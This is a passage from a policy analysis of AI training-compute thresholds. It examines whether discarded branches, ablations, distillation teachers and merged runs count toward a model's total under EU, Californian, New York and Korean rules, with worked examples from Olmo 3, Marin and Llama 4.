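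If the reported figure is 8.5 × 10^24, the true figure can therefore be anywhere from 5.95 × 10^24 to 11.05 × 10^24, a range that includes the threshold. The permitted error of 2.55 × 10^24 is slightly larger than the compute used on the entire abandoned branch.

The same calculation works for the other totals:

| Count | Reported total (× 10^24) | Range within 30% (× 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 7.0 | 4.9 to 9.1 |
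| Commission's rule | 8.5 | 5.95 to 11.05 |
| Commission's rule, branch merged | 11.0 | 7.7 to 14.3 |
| Whole project | 12.5 | 8.75 to 16.25 |

Only the final-run figure is clearly on one side of the threshold. If an estimate is between about 7.7 and 14.3 × 10^24, the true figure could be on either side. For a project of this size, then, whether to include a branch may matter no more than the estimate of how well the chips were running.

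The margin allows for imprecise estimates, but a developer may not use it to leave out something that the rule includes. A developer whose estimate reaches 10^25 should notify, whatever the uncertainty. A developer whose estimate is lower may still have to notify early if it can foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold. The Commission does not put a percentage on that phrase, so a developer with an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 has to decide for itself whether its model meets that description.

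The Commission can classify a model differently from what its compute count suggests. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission will consider, among other things, how far the compute exceeds 10^25. The merged model in the example is only 10% over, which should help. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, so leaving a branch out of the total removes the presumption but does not guarantee that the model escapes the extra duties.

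### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, is much less detailed. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (statute text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total "shall include" the compute for "the original training run" and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition does not mention synthetic data, experiments or abandoned branches.

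The most natural reading is that an abandoned branch does not count. The legislature defined the compute with which a particular model "was trained", and compute spent on a different version that was later dropped did not train the released model. The legislature also referred to the original training run in the singular, and it could easily have told developers to add up all their attempts if it had wanted them to.

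Two textual arguments support counting discarded branches. "Include" usually introduces an incomplete list, so the named items may be only a minimum. And if a developer fine-tunes one base model in two ways and releases only one result, the discarded fine-tuning was also a modification that it applied to "a preceding foundation model". Both arguments have some merit, but neither seems strong enough to outweigh the wording that ties the compute to the model that "was trained". No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question.

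An abandoned run can still bring a developer under SB 53. The law covers any "frontier developer", including a company that has "initiated the training" of a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A company that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 and gives up at 6 × 10^25 seems to fall under the law because of what it planned. But the abandoned run adds nothing to the total of any model the company releases later. The EU has no close equivalent. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A planned release can trigger a duty to notify during training, but an abandoned model that never reaches the market mostly stays outside the rules.

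New York now uses nearly the same definition. Its governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the result closely tracks California's law. In a more detailed comparison written while the amendment was pending, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, Gluck found that both texts use the figure of 10^26 and count the original run and later modifications, so New York's law has the same gap about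 abandoned branches.

As Gluck points out, New York gave its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, so the department may be able to decide what compute counts without new legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can work out before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two considerations favour counting only the final run, since a developer can plan the size of a run but not the number of failures that will come before it.

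If every figure in the invented project is multiplied by ten, the final run takes 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the whole project takes 1.25 × 10^26. Adding the abandoned branch to the final run gives 9.5 × 10^25, just below the American laws' threshold of 10^26. Adding the synthetic data as well gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. Whether this model is a frontier model therefore depends on whether the branch and the synthetic data both count, and neither statute expressly answers either question.

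These numbers are close to those of real products. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models are below 10^26, and a whole-project count could push some of them over that threshold, although nobody outside the company can say which. Anthropic might be a frontier developer either way, since one larger model is enough. But SB 53 attaches some duties to each frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report before or at release, and those duties depend on the individual model's count.

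### South Korea and two abandoned US rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also bases safety duties on the cumulative compute used in training, and the government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The word "cumulative" does not by itself make clear whether an abandoned branch counts, and it was equally unclear in the EU until the Commission explained it.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not make clear whether even fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have restricted the export of some models' weights above the same threshold, but the Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

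### Limits on each run

All of these laws attribute compute to a particular model. Some treaty proposals regulate training runs instead. In 2025, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, published a draft international agreement. The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, whether or not the developer plans to release the result.

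Under a limit of this kind, nobody has to decide whether a discarded branch belongs to another model's total, because the limit applies to the branch's own compute. In the invented project, the final run of 7.0 × 10^24 would break the limit, and so would the abandoned branch of 2.5 × 10^24. Deleting the branch's weights would not excuse the developer. This fits the proposal's purpose of stopping anyone from creating a dangerous model, since a model can be stolen or used internally before it is discarded.

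A limit on each run has the opposite weakness when the discarded work is split into many small runs. The ablations in the example took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total, but a single ablation might take a hundredth of that. The limit would allow all of them, no matter how many the developer ran or how much it learned from them.

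## The argument that discarded branches add nothing to the final model

The EU's guidance leaves most discarded branches out of a model's training compute, and the American statutes probably do too. The argument for leaving them out has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A compute threshold serves to pick out capable models, so a model's count should approximate what the model can do.
2. What a model can do depends on its weights.
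3. Operations on a discarded branch did not shape the released model's weights.
4. Those operations therefore should not count.

The argument's first premise comes from the usual case for thresholds, in which Heim and Koessler link compute to capability and capability to risk. Someone who wants a threshold to identify well-resourced developers would reject that premise. But the two main published statements of the argument are about capability, so it is fair to judge it on those terms first.

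### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

Developers often experiment with versions of a model that they later drop. *Measuring Training Compute*, a May 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, recommends leaving the operations used to train these versions out of the training compute count, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model".

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that large AI developers set up to work on safety. When the brief came out, its members were its four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). Amazon and Meta joined later that month. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee that it had the same six members (Meserole, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Each member must commit to at least three years of financial support, according to the Forum's *Membership* page.

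The recommendation therefore lowers the training compute totals of the companies that fund the Forum. The effect could be large, since Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The Forum's funding is a reason to examine the argument closely, but the argument could still be right.

Several of the Forum's other principles rest on the same idea, that operations should count only if they add to the final model's abilities. The clearest example is the exclusion of recomputation. During training, the backward pass through a model uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. The Forum leaves out these repeated operations because they save memory without making the model more capable.

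The Forum also wants developers to count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, because it holds that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. If a developer joins separately trained models and then trains them further as one, all the compute counts. A chatbot and a safety filter that were never trained together are two models with separate totals.

The Forum gives a different reason for one principle, which is that a developer with several versions of the same base model above a threshold should report only the best of them in a given period, such as six months. The Forum argues that assessing every version would cost a great deal and add little information.

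### The two-question test

Erben and colleagues defend the argument more fully in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, published in October 2025, three months after the Commission's guidelines. They built on the Forum's brief, so the two defences are not independent.

Their main rule is to count all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's weights. In unclear cases, they count computation if it itself changed the final model's weights, or if it produced training material specific to that model in its state at the time.

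Ordinary pre-training passes at the first question. The second covers cases like AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Training on the resulting move took only about 10^11, some 540 times fewer. The search changed no weights, but it produced examples suited to that program at that stage of its learning, which would have been much less useful to a different program. Erben and colleagues therefore count all of the search compute.

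The test can also split a single technique. In direct preference optimisation, which Ai2 used for *Tülu 3*, developers collect pairs of answers and train the model to favour the better one in each pair. The work goes as follows:

1. Several models, including the one in training, write answers to a set of prompts.
2. Another model grades the answers, and the developer sorts them into pairs.
3. A frozen copy of the model calculates how likely it would have been to give each answer.
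4. The model trains on the pairs, using the frozen copy's figures as a baseline.

Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to write and grade the answers, because another developer could train a different model on them. They count the training itself and the frozen copy's calculations, which are no use for any other model. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, the counted compute was about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 used to train the original model.

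Training a discarded branch updates the branch's own weights, not the deployed model's. If the developer also never used the branch's outputs as training material, then on this argument the branch does not count. Erben and colleagues include discarded branches and failed experiments in their list of typical exclusions. They accept that experiments use significant compute, but see them as contributing to "the general advancement of the field", much as every new model draws on earlier research.

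For the invented project in the previous section, the test gives 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the final-run count, if other developers could reuse the synthetic data. The Commission's rule gives 8.5 × 10^24 because it counts private synthetic data whether or not anyone could reuse it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act's recital says to count synthetic data generation, which is hard to reconcile with their own recommendation.

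### Two developers with identical weights

The best argument for leaving out discarded branches is a thought experiment. Suppose two developers release models with identical weights, and each used 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its final run. Before that run, the first developer had used 10^24 FLOP on failed versions and the second had used 10^25.

Because the two models have the same weights, they have the same abilities, would get the same results in any safety test, and would be equally useful to a criminal. Counting compute for the whole project gives 9 × 10^24 for the first model and 1.8 × 10^25 for the second, so only the second crosses the EU threshold. If the second model needs safeguards, so does the first, and a rule about models should treat them alike. Counting only the final run does this, because it gives 8 × 10^24 for each model.

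If a developer published its data, code and settings, another could repeat the final run and get nearly the same weights without repeating the failed branches.

The example assumes that a model's abilities lie in its weights, which is close enough to the truth here. A model's performance also depends on the tools it can use and how long it reasons, but those don't normally come from a discarded branch. What the developer's staff learn from a failed branch may improve the next model, but it can't make this one more capable once its weights are final.

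Once someone knows what a set of weights can do, knowing how many failures came before doesn't help them judge the danger. But a regulator with that knowledge would not need a compute threshold. Thresholds apply earlier, sometimes before the final run has finished, when the regulator has to guess from a few facts. The example also holds the weights fixed, although developers usually run experiments to improve them. If two developers were planning final runs of equal size and one had done ten times as many experiments, a regulator who knew nothing else would have some reason to expect a better model from that one.

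The principle of treating equal models equally also counts against every compute threshold, including one based on the final run. Two models can have the same abilities even if their final runs used very different amounts of compute, because models differ so much in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. A threshold may then cover only one of them. Defenders of thresholds accept such errors because a threshold is only a first filter, and the EU can correct both for models it wrongly covers and for models it misses. They would need a further reason to reject the errors that come from counting discarded branches.

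One possible reason is that those errors are larger or more frequent. That may well be true, but the example of identical weights can't establish it, because it doesn't tell us how often discarded work accompanies better models.

### What "not explicitly included" leaves open

The claim that a discarded branch did not shape the released weights could mean that none of the branch's weight updates went into the released model, which is true by definition. It could also mean that the released weights would have been the same without the branch, which is often false. Excluding discarded branches from a count meant to track capability requires the second claim, but the Forum's wording supports only the first.

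A developer with enough memory could skip every recomputation and still end up with the same weights, but one that skipped every failed experiment would probably end up with different weights, because it would have had to guess at choices that the experiments settled. The Forum excludes both kinds of compute. It says that recomputation does not increase the model's capability, but it makes no such claim about discarded branches.

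The European Commission accepts that compute can contribute through lessons learnt by humans, but it exempts compute that helps only in this way.

The two-question test has a similar difficulty. Erben and colleagues count active learning, in which a developer chooses the next training data based on the model's current performance. Suppose a developer pauses a run halfway, trains two copies on different mixtures of data for a while, and continues with the better one. The dropped copy helped the developer choose the data, and the choice depended on this particular model's state. This is close to active learning, but the study would exclude the dropped copy as a discarded branch.

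Their annex also gives three conditions for excluding an operation:

- It does not directly update the deployed model's weights.
- Nothing it produces goes into the calculations that update those weights.
- The developer could have carried it out at any time without affecting the result of training.

Erben and colleagues do not say whether an operation has to meet all three conditions. If it does, many experiments fail the last one. For example, a test that determines how much data to use in the final run has to take place before that run. These may be only drafting problems, since the list of exclusions makes their intention clear. But they mean that the list, more than the reasoning behind it, excludes discarded branches.

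Erben and colleagues also do not always count every operation that contributed to the final weights. When a developer merges two models, they count the compute behind both, though they concede that merging usually adds less ability than the total suggests. But when ten models of 10^25 FLOP each are combined into one mixture-of-experts model, they recommend counting only the largest, so the total is 10^25 instead of 10^26. They argue that such a combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already had, and that the method is practical. They therefore let a judgement about capability override the record of which operations produced the weights. If that judgement can justify leaving out compute when the full count would overstate what a model can do, it is hard to rule out in principle using it to include discarded branches when the count would otherwise be too low.

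### Secret findings and shared knowledge

It makes sense to see experiments as progress for the whole field when developers publish the results. DeepSeek described its ablations for DeepSeek-V3, and Hugging Face published a long account of its work on SmolLM3. Anyone can use those findings, so it would be odd to count all the compute behind them toward one model.

Many large developers publish much less. Erben and colleagues report that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use. They had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. If a company keeps an experiment's results secret, the field does not advance, at least until staff change jobs or outsiders work out the method. Meanwhile, the company's own models benefit, which is presumably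 why it paid for the experiment.

Defenders of the exclusion can reasonably reply that every new language model depends on years of shared research, some of which took a great deal of compute, and no existing rule adds that compute to the model's total. Private findings are shared too, among all of a company's later models. If one failed experiment improves five of them, a regulator would have to count its compute toward all five, divide it among them or choose one. And if only secret findings counted, the experiment's compute would stop counting once the company published the findings, even though the model had not changed.

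That last result is strange, but the EU makes a similar distinction between private and public synthetic data, because the Commission says public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Erben and colleagues would avoid the problem by leaving out all reusable synthetic data, and they warn against treating developers who make such data differently from those who buy it.

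A rule for private findings would be harder to apply than one for private data. A developer can record how many operations went into making a dataset, but a finding may be a hunch that became more plausible after twenty small runs, some of which were done for other projects.

The reply about shared knowledge is strongest for general findings, such as a better way to filter text, which can improve many models. It is weaker for a comparison between two versions of one model, which may be of little use elsewhere. Erben and colleagues exclude reusable work because it does not belong to any one model. By that standard, there is a stronger case for counting discarded work that is specific to one model than for counting general research, although they treat both the same way. The compute involved may be small, as it probably was for the rewinds in PaLM's training. But a full-length rival version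 that is rejected in favor of the released one could take as much compute as the final run.

### Evidence that is not a cause

A discarded branch might still belong in the count even if it had no influence on the released weights, because a proxy for capability can use evidence that is not a cause of capability. Doctors take a patient's temperature to look for an infection, although the fever did not cause the infection. Similarly, a lot of discarded work could be a sign of a capable model if the developers who can afford it also tend to have better data and more skilled staff.

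Besides a claim about what shaped the weights, the argument therefore needs evidence that a count without discarded branches is at least as good a guide to capability as one that includes them. Nobody has published the data to test that.

There are still reasons to doubt that simply adding the discarded compute would help. Let F be the operations in the final run and D the operations in discarded work. A whole-project count treats the model as if it came from a single run of F + D. As an estimate of capability, that is accurate only if the discarded work made the final run more efficient by a factor of

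1 + D ÷ F

For the second developer in the thought experiment, the factor is 1 + 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^24), or 2.25. For OpenAI in 2024, it would be about 5.7 if D included all R&D compute outside final runs and a dollar bought twice as many operations in a final run as elsewhere. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold yearly gain, so an improvement of that size is possible. But that estimate covers progress across many developers, including methods anyone could copy, and one company's unpublished experiments would have to achieve almost as much on their own.

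A large amount of discarded compute can also be a sign of mistakes. A careless developer can discard more than a skilful one and still produce a worse model. For example, the bug that forced Hugging Face to restart SmolLM3's training added to the discarded compute, but presumably left the model no better than if the team had avoided it.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that a simple sum of pre-training and post-training compute may become a steadily worse proxy for a model's ability, because post-training can add more ability per operation. For example, Erben and colleagues cite Tülu 3, whose average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2 after preference training that used a tiny fraction of the model's compute. If a total is already misleading because it weights very different operations equally, adding discarded work at full weight could make it more so.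 But Epoch AI also points out that current measures miss other uses of compute that matter for performance, so a narrow count is not necessarily accurate either.

### The value of a clear line

Another defence of the exclusion is that a clear rule is worth some loss of accuracy, even if discarded work contributes to a model. Erben and colleagues point out that developers make plans that can run for several years, and that a predictable definition protects them from sudden restrictions. They describe a company that trains a model with a technique outside the current definition and plans its release assuming that the extra duties will not apply. If the definition changes before the release, the company has to reconsider its plans and perhaps the model itself.

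They also warn that any threshold pushes developers towards methods that use little compute, and may discourage research that needs a lot of compute now but is useful later. A whole-project count would extend that pressure to every experiment. A developer close to the threshold might cancel a comparison that would have shown which of two versions was safer. Excluding discarded work would let the developer run the comparison without affecting the total.

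But clarity alone is not a reason to count only the final run, because "count everything" is at least as easy to state and avoids arguments about what contributed to a model. The main difficulty with counting everything is practical, since a developer would have to record its experiments and decide which model each one belonged to. Erben and colleagues take this burden into account by setting a high bar for including any technique and letting developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it.

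That allowance is too small to cover much of the discarded work. Such work took 37% of the GPU-hours for SmolLM3, and the share at large companies is probably higher. A regulator could not dismiss amounts like these as negligible, so the case for excluding them depends on the burden of tracking them and on how little can be learned from them about the released model.

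## Ways in which discarded work can reach the final model

A discarded branch can still shape the released model if the developer reuses its weights, trains the released model on its outputs, or uses its results to decide what to do next. The argument for leaving out discarded branches assumes that they had no such influence.

The table lists these routes from most to least direct. It omits a whole-project count, which includes the compute behind all of them, and covers only a final-run count and the Commission's rule. The Commission's rule is a contribution count because it starts from whatever contributed to the model's capabilities.

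| What reaches the released model | Final-run count | Commission's contribution count |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through merging or a restart | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs of an unreleased model | No | Producing private data counts, training the unreleased model does not |
| The choice of the best run | Winning run only | Winning run only, if a person chooses |
| Settings calculated from small runs | No | Unclear |
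| Lessons learnt by researchers | No | No |
| Conclusions drawn by AI agents | No | Yes on a literal reading |

### Merging a branch back in

Developers usually pick the best model from a set of runs and discard the other checkpoints, according to *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026). They can instead average the models' weights, so that a weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another becomes 0.3 in the merged model. Averaging tends to work only when the runs started from the same checkpoint, because their weights are then still similar.

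Ai2 merged two training runs to make its open 32-billion-parameter model, as *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. After pre-training on about 5.5 trillion tokens, the team trained the model on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. It ran this stage twice from the same checkpoint, with different random seeds, and averaged the weights of the two resulting models. The merged model beat one run by 2.9 points and the other by 1.6 on a group of mathematics tests, so the team continued training from it. Early tests on the 7-billion-parameter version showed no similar gain, and the team used a single run for that model.

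By the six-operations formula, each midtraining run of the larger model took about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2% of the 1.06 × 10^24 used for pre-training. Both runs count under the Commission's rule. A final-run count should also include both, since the released weights contain updates from each, although a developer might read "final run" as a single continuous run and leave one out. If Ai2 had kept only the better run, the other would have been a discarded branch and neither count would have included it, even though Ai2 would have used the same amount of compute.

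Merging is not rare. For an earlier family of models, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 averaged three or four checkpoints per model. On all six data mixtures it tried, an average of three was at least as good as any single run. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports that, for a small model, the average of three parallel runs beat each of them on a mathematics benchmark. *Model soups need only one ingredient* calls the method impractical for large models because it works best with many varied versions. Ai2 limited the extra compute by splitting the runs only after pre-training, which they all shared.

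To avoid double counting, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding the compute unique to each run. For Olmo 3, this gives 1.06 × 10^24 plus twice 1.9 × 10^22, or about 1.09 × 10^24 FLOP up to the end of midtraining. Counting each merged model's full history separately would give almost double.

### Restarting from an abandoned run

A discarded branch and the released model normally share all training up to the point where they split, so only the branch's later training is discarded. If a developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint and continues from there, the training before that checkpoint contributes to the released weights, even if the developer regards the original run as a failure.

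Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes such a case. The open project Marin was training a 32-billion-parameter model with a design similar to Meta's Llama 3 when persistent jumps in the loss appeared at around 70,000 steps. The team first rebuilt the records kept by the optimiser (the procedure that decides how far to move each weight), then switched to a different optimiser. Neither fix worked for long. The team then added a step to the model's design that keeps the numbers inside its attention layers under control, and loaded the old weights from step 80,000 into the new design. The loss got worse at first, but it recovered within about 10 billion tokens and stopped jumping.

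The team needed two attempts at the cooldown, the last stage of pre-training, in which the updates to the weights gradually shrink. It abandoned the first, called Bison, returned to step 160,000 and ran a second, called Mantis.

| Part of the Marin run | Tokens (trillions) | In the final weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unstable design | 2.679 | Yes |
| Attempted repairs | about 0.02 | No |
| New design | 2.684 | Yes |
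| Bison cooldown | 1.074 | No |
| Mantis cooldown | 1.074 | Yes |

Marin gives the final model's total as 6.437 trillion tokens, which excludes the repairs and Bison. Training on those tokens took about 1.24 × 10^24 FLOP, and the excluded work took another 2.1 × 10^23, or 17% as much. The unstable first phase makes up 42% of the counted tokens. Because the design had changed, a developer who wanted a lower figure could say that it had abandoned one model and trained another. The Commission's rule prevents this by counting the compute used to produce any weights that a model starts from.

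### Learning from an unreleased model

A model can also pass on abilities through its outputs. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, so each example carries more information than in ordinary training, which shows the student only the token that came next. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case in which the student kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

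Epoch AI points out that distillation uses compute to train the student, train the teacher, and run the teacher to produce its predictions. Most rules count only the student's training. For Llama 4, that would leave out the compute used to train and run Behemoth, an unreleased model that Meta used as a teacher. According to *llama 4*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's personal site, Meta later abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly. If so, Meta trained Llama 4 with help from a model it later discarded.

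The student, Maverick, has 17 billion active parameters, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), and Meta trained it on 22 trillion tokens, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. With the figures already given for Behemoth, the three amounts are roughly:

| Compute | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training Maverick | 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Training Behemoth | 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 |
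| Running Behemoth on all of Maverick's data | 2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 |

Counting only the final run puts Maverick at less than a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission lets developers leave out the training of a teacher model, so the 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Behemoth, Maverick's teacher, does not count. Behemoth's predictions are harder to classify. If they are private synthetic data, the compute used to generate them counts, and Maverick would cross the threshold once Behemoth had processed about 13.5 trillion of Maverick's training tokens.

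There are two reasons to doubt that it did. First, Epoch AI treats distillation and synthetic data as different techniques, because a student in distillation learns from probabilities rather than generated text, and the Commission may make the same distinction. Second, Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" Maverick, which usually means that the teacher makes its predictions while it is still being trained. The compute for those predictions may then count as part of Behemoth's training, which is exempt. Meta also hasn't said how many of Maverick's tokens Behemoth processed.

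Counting all of Behemoth's training compute would overstate Maverick's. Maverick's total would be at least 5.4 × 10^25 operations, more than that of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but a small student is unlikely to absorb everything a teacher of Behemoth's size has learned. If the teacher is no longer changing, Erben and colleagues count the operations used to run it but not those used to train it.

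Generated text is a simpler case. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained on synthetic data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that generating this data took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The Commission's rule would count that compute if the data were private, whether the model that generated it was a commercial product or a discarded branch.

### Keeping the best of several runs

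Sometimes a developer uses the discarded runs only to identify the best run. After the first release of Olmo 3, for example, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. That run's weights went into the next model, Olmo 3.1.

Naming the winner among N runs takes at most log2 N bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For 100 runs, that is under 7 bits, while the model's weights are billions of numbers. This difference does not by itself show that the losing runs contributed almost nothing.

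But the number of bits says how long it takes to name the winner, not how much better the winner is. Suppose that the quality of runs follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation measures how much the runs typically vary. The expected quality of the best run then rises with the number of runs:

| Number of runs | Bits needed to name the best | Expected lead of the best over the average |
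|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 |

The gain from picking the best run depends on how much the runs vary. Olmo 3's two midtraining runs differed by 1.3 points in mathematics. Two runs are far too few to measure a standard deviation, but if that gap is typical, the standard deviation is about 1.2 points and the best of ten runs would be about 1.8 points above the average. The merged model was about 2.3 points above the average of its two ingredients, so merging two runs may have helped more than picking the best of ten would have.

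A gain of 1.8 points is small for ten times the compute. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, a single run with ten times the compute could raise a score from 50% to nearly 70%. The comparison is loose because the tests are different and the Olmo runs repeated only midtraining. Still, a whole-project count would treat ten competing runs as one run ten times as large, which probably overstates what selection achieves when only the random seed differs. The best of ten runs could be far better than the average if the runs differ in design, because such runs vary more.

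Part of the winner's lead is also luck, because test scores are imprecise. If half the variance between scores is measurement error, the best of ten will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, but only about half of that lead will be real. *Trajectory Soup* (2026), a study of merging checkpoints from several branches, acknowledges a version of this problem. The study used the same validation signal to rank checkpoints and to choose which combination to report, so the reported scores are not fully independent of the selection.

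### Losing runs and losing samples

The Commission's rule counts rejected samples of private synthetic data but not rejected versions of a model, although the two kinds of search are statistically very similar. If sample quality follows a normal distribution, the best 10 of 100 samples are on average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, close to the 1.5 expected for the best of ten runs. Identifying those 10 samples takes only about 44 bits.

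Losing training runs and losing samples both matter because nobody knows the winners in advance. One might object that a developer who knew the winning seed could have trained that run alone, but the same objection applies to samples, since a developer who knew which would win could have generated only those.

A more promising distinction is whether a person or a program makes the choice. Programs usually grade samples in bulk, while a researcher may look at the results of five runs and pick one. The researcher's choice fits the Commission's exemption for compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans. The exemption fits less well if a script keeps the run with the highest score. Whether the discarded runs count would then depend on whether somebody looked at the scores before the script acted, which makes no difference to what the model can do.

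The best reason to treat discarded answers differently from discarded training runs is that filtering answers has a larger effect. It can turn a set of mostly wrong answers into a set of mostly right ones, and training on wrong answers can damage a model. Choosing between runs that differ only in their random seed changes much less. This would justify leaving those runs out of the count, but it is a weak reason to leave out a full-length run with a different design.

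### Settings calculated from small runs

Just as Meta used small test models to choose the size of its Llama 3 flagship, Ai2 used them to calculate how much of each kind of text should go into Olmo 3's pre-training data:

1. It trained many small models of 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, every one with a different mixture of text.
2. It tested them and fitted an equation for each task that predicts performance from the mixture.
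3. It ran a search for the mixture with the best predicted average.

Ai2 trained about five small models for every category of text, or about 120 for the 24 topics in its web data. Each took 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP, for a total of about 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/16,000 of the compute used to pre-train the 32-billion-parameter model. Ai2 then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the calculated mixture. They performed better on average than models trained on the web data in its natural proportions, and worse on only 13 of 54 tasks.

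Here a small amount of discarded compute affected everything that followed. Counting it would be harmless but almost pointless, because it would raise Olmo 3's total training compute by less than 0.01%.

Other methods take more. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several and finds that the number of runs is a poor guide to how much compute they use, because some train hundreds of tiny models and others train fewer models at full size. Developers also recalculate mixtures when their data changes. *Olmix* (2026) follows a mixture through five such changes. Recalculating it took between 216 and 272 small runs in total, depending on how much of the earlier mixture the researchers reused.

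Some settings still need tests at full size. For one stage of Olmo 3's fine-tuning, Ai2 tried four learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights. The four runs went in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and used almost 37,000 GPU-hours in total.

It is unclear whether a calculated data mixture counts as a lesson learnt by humans. A mixture search resembles the exploratory research that the Commission exempts, and a researcher starts it and sees the result. But nobody has to understand why the mixture works, and a program could pass the numbers straight to the final run. On a strict reading, the small runs used in the search contribute through a calculation rather than a human lesson, so the exemption does not apply.

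Ai2's case falls between these descriptions. The equations produced the proportions, but people decided that code should make up 25% of one mixture, limited how often any text could repeat, and chose the tests that defined a good result. The exemption requires that the compute helps *only* through lessons people learn from it, so a partly automatic procedure could fall outside it. Erben and colleagues' two-question test gives a clearer answer. It excludes the small runs because they neither update the final model's weights nor depend on its current state.

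### Lessons learnt by researchers

The least direct of the older routes is through what researchers learn. They look at what went wrong in one run and plan the next one differently. Neither a final-run count nor the Commission's rule includes the first run, however much researchers learned from it.

Marin's abandoned Bison cooldown is a good example of discarded work shaping a later model, because its successor, Mantis, started from the same checkpoint and used the same number of tokens. Bison did unexpectedly badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team traced this to Bison's training data, which accidentally contained the test questions in a different format. A late shift in the training loss also led the team to suspect that its method of shuffling the data left similar texts close together. The team changed the shuffling method and replaced the mathematics data for Mantis.

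| Test | Bison | Mantis |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 |

None of Bison's weights reached the final model, but the final model would probably have been worse if the team hadn't trained Bison first. Even so, Bison's 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP may not belong in a measure of capability, because a more careful team might have found the contaminated data beforehand, gone straight to Mantis, and reached the same result with less compute. The team also added Python code to the data partway through Mantis, so what it learned from Bison does not explain all of the improvement in programming.

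Ai2 searched for midtraining data more deliberately. For mathematics alone, the team considered 25 data sources and ran 80 short tests before settling on five sources. A standard test used 10 billion tokens, so the 80 tests may have used up to 800 billion, eight times as many as the final mixture contains. The team developed its recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the tests took no more than about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That upper limit is nearly twice the compute of one midtraining run for the 32-billion-parameter model.

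It also tested five complete versions of the mixture. Between the first and the fifth, the average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1 and the mathematics score from 47.4 to 57.1. The Commission's rule treats these tests and Bison alike, but the tests look more like a contribution to the model because they were a planned search for a better mixture, whereas Bison led to the discovery of a mistake.

### Experiments run and interpreted by AI agents

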